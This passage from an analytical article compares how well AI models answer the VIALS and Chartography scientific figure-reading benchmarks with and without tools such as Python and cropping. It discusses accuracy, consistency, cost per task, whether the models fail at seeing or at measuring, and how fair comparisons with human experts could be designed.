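| Leading models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra |
| Tools | None | Python, plus an image viewer for models that accept images |
| Length of an attempt | One reply | Up to 100 turns |
| Reasoning setting | Each company's default | High or maximum for the leading models |
| Model that marked the answers | GPT-5-mini | GPT-6 Luna |

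The rise from 17% to 64% is therefore not a measure of how much models improved in three months. A better guide to the effect of tools is a test from August, in which Lau and colleagues ran the same models with and without them. The table shows average accuracy and cost per attempt, with every model using the same harness:

| Model | No tools | Tools | Cost, no tools | Cost, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
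| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | $0.07 | $0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | $0.24 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | $0.01 | $0.37 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | $0.05 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | $0.02 | $0.72 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | under $0.01 | $0.01 |

Tools probably account for most of the rise. GPT-6 Astra, which came second on VIALS-AA, solved 63% of the tasks on all three attempts (its pass^3 score) and about three-quarters at least once. Its average accuracy must therefore have been roughly 67% to 71%, only slightly above Claude Opus 5's score with tools in August. Some of that difference could come from the new harness, the higher reasoning settings or leaked answers, since the tasks were public by then.

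Skill with tools seems partly separate from skill at reading images. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied without tools, but Gemini scored 20 points higher with them. The harness also affects scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GLM-4.6V's decline with tools might mean a weak model loses more from faulty commands than it gains from a closer look.

### Consistency, tool calls and cost

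The leading models on VIALS-AA are much more consistent than the best models were in August. GPT-6 Astra failed about 40 tasks on every attempt, but it solved about 84% of the rest every time. In August, the corresponding share for Gemini 3.7 Flash without tools was only about half. Tools may partly explain the difference, because a program that measures the same mark twice gives the same number twice. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also had tools and was less consistent. It too solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 45% of all tasks on all three attempts (pass^3).

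Making more tool calls doesn't reliably improve the score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many calls per task. Artificial Analysis found that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. These models may need less help or be better at recognising when they have seen enough. With 161 tasks, chance can move a score by about 7 points either way, so the order of the top few models is unreliable.

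Cost varied much more than accuracy. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.02 per task and Grok 4.7 cost $1.77. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%.

Lau and colleagues regard cost as a serious drawback of tools, because runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as many tokens. The dollar cost increased less, by a factor of 3 to 56. For the six models that improved, each additional correct answer cost about $0.85 to $5. Experts averaged 16 minutes per task, which would cost $16 at $60 an hour. Tools were therefore already fairly cheap for a single question, provided that checking the answer didn't take another 16 minutes.

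The objection is stronger for large screening experiments, which can produce images of cells under hundreds of thousands of conditions. At Claude Opus 5's August price, reading 100,000 images with tools would have cost about $92,000. At GPT-6.1 Sol's November price, the same job would cost about $6,000, roughly what Opus 5 would have cost without tools.

### Chartography with and without tools

Claude's gains on Chartography were even larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives scores for three Claude models with and without tools, each averaged over five runs at the highest effort setting. The tools were a cropping function and a container, an isolated computing environment that held the image file and standard software libraries.

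| Model | No tools | Tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 76% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% | 77% |

Surge AI lists Opus 5 at 27.3% without tools. The difference from 29.6% is small enough to come from chance or slightly different marking, but 29.6% is the better figure to compare with 83.0% because both come from the same tester.

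Tools raised scores more than several months of progress in models did, if Surge AI's leaderboard scores were all obtained without tools. Anthropic confirms that this was the case for two of the models Surge AI tested. Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard in November with 71.6%, below the 75.0% that the much older Opus 4.8 reached with tools. The benefit of tools should shrink as models improve, since tools can add at most 28.4 points to a score of 71.6%.

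Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored considerably higher with both tools and reasoning than with longer reasoning alone, at the same or lower cost. Tools helped less on GDP.pdf, a test of long professional documents, where they raised the share of marking criteria that Opus 5 met from 83.4% to 85.5%. Much of that test involves finding and comparing printed text, which models can already read well.

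### Could the models not see, or not measure?

Lau and colleagues attribute the gain on VIALS to a "perception gap", meaning that the models had much of the necessary knowledge but couldn't apply it just by looking. But the gain doesn't show whether the models failed to see a detail or saw it and couldn't turn it into a number.

Both problems probably contribute. Answers on Chartography often have to fall within a narrow range, and a person might see that a curve passes just above a gridline but still need a ruler to say by how much. Tools removed about three-quarters of Opus 5's errors on this test, compared with about half of Claude Mythos Preview's on CharXiv, which depends less on reading exact values from an axis. One would expect this difference if measuring without tools were a large part of the difficulty.

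Shrinking the image probably explains only a small part of Opus 5's errors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3% on Chartography without tools, far more than Opus 5 did, although Anthropic applies the same image-size limit to both. Unless the newer model had learned the published answers, the images Opus 5 received must have contained enough detail for many of the charts it misread. Opus 5 either encoded that detail poorly or didn't use it.

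The published scores can't show whether the models' main problem is seeing figures or measuring them, because the models received cropping and code tools together. A clearer test would run the same model without tools, with cropping only, and with both cropping and code. The main problem would be seeing if cropping alone produced most of the gain, and measuring if the gain came only with code. Even cropping gives a model more tokens and a second look, so it doesn't test only how well the model sees.

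### Should people have the same tools?

Whether models and experts should have measuring tools in a comparison depends on its purpose. Neither should have them if the aim is to test whether a model reads a figure as well as an expert does by eye, which is the comparison Lau and colleagues prefer. To find out whether a laboratory could hand the work to a model, both should have the tools they would normally use. Giving a biologist the same Python libraries as the model would be equal treatment only if the biologist could program. Software for measuring bands and counting cells would be a fairer match, and the comparison should report time and cost for both sides.

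Zooming is harder to classify, because people enlarge an image or lean closer without thinking of this as using a tool. Even the comparison by eye could reasonably allow cropping and enlargement, and exclude only guide lines, pixel measurements and calculations.

Whether human experts can use measurement software could change their score considerably. On the VIALS blot question with the 5% difference, for example, a biologist would probably need densitometry software to get the order right.
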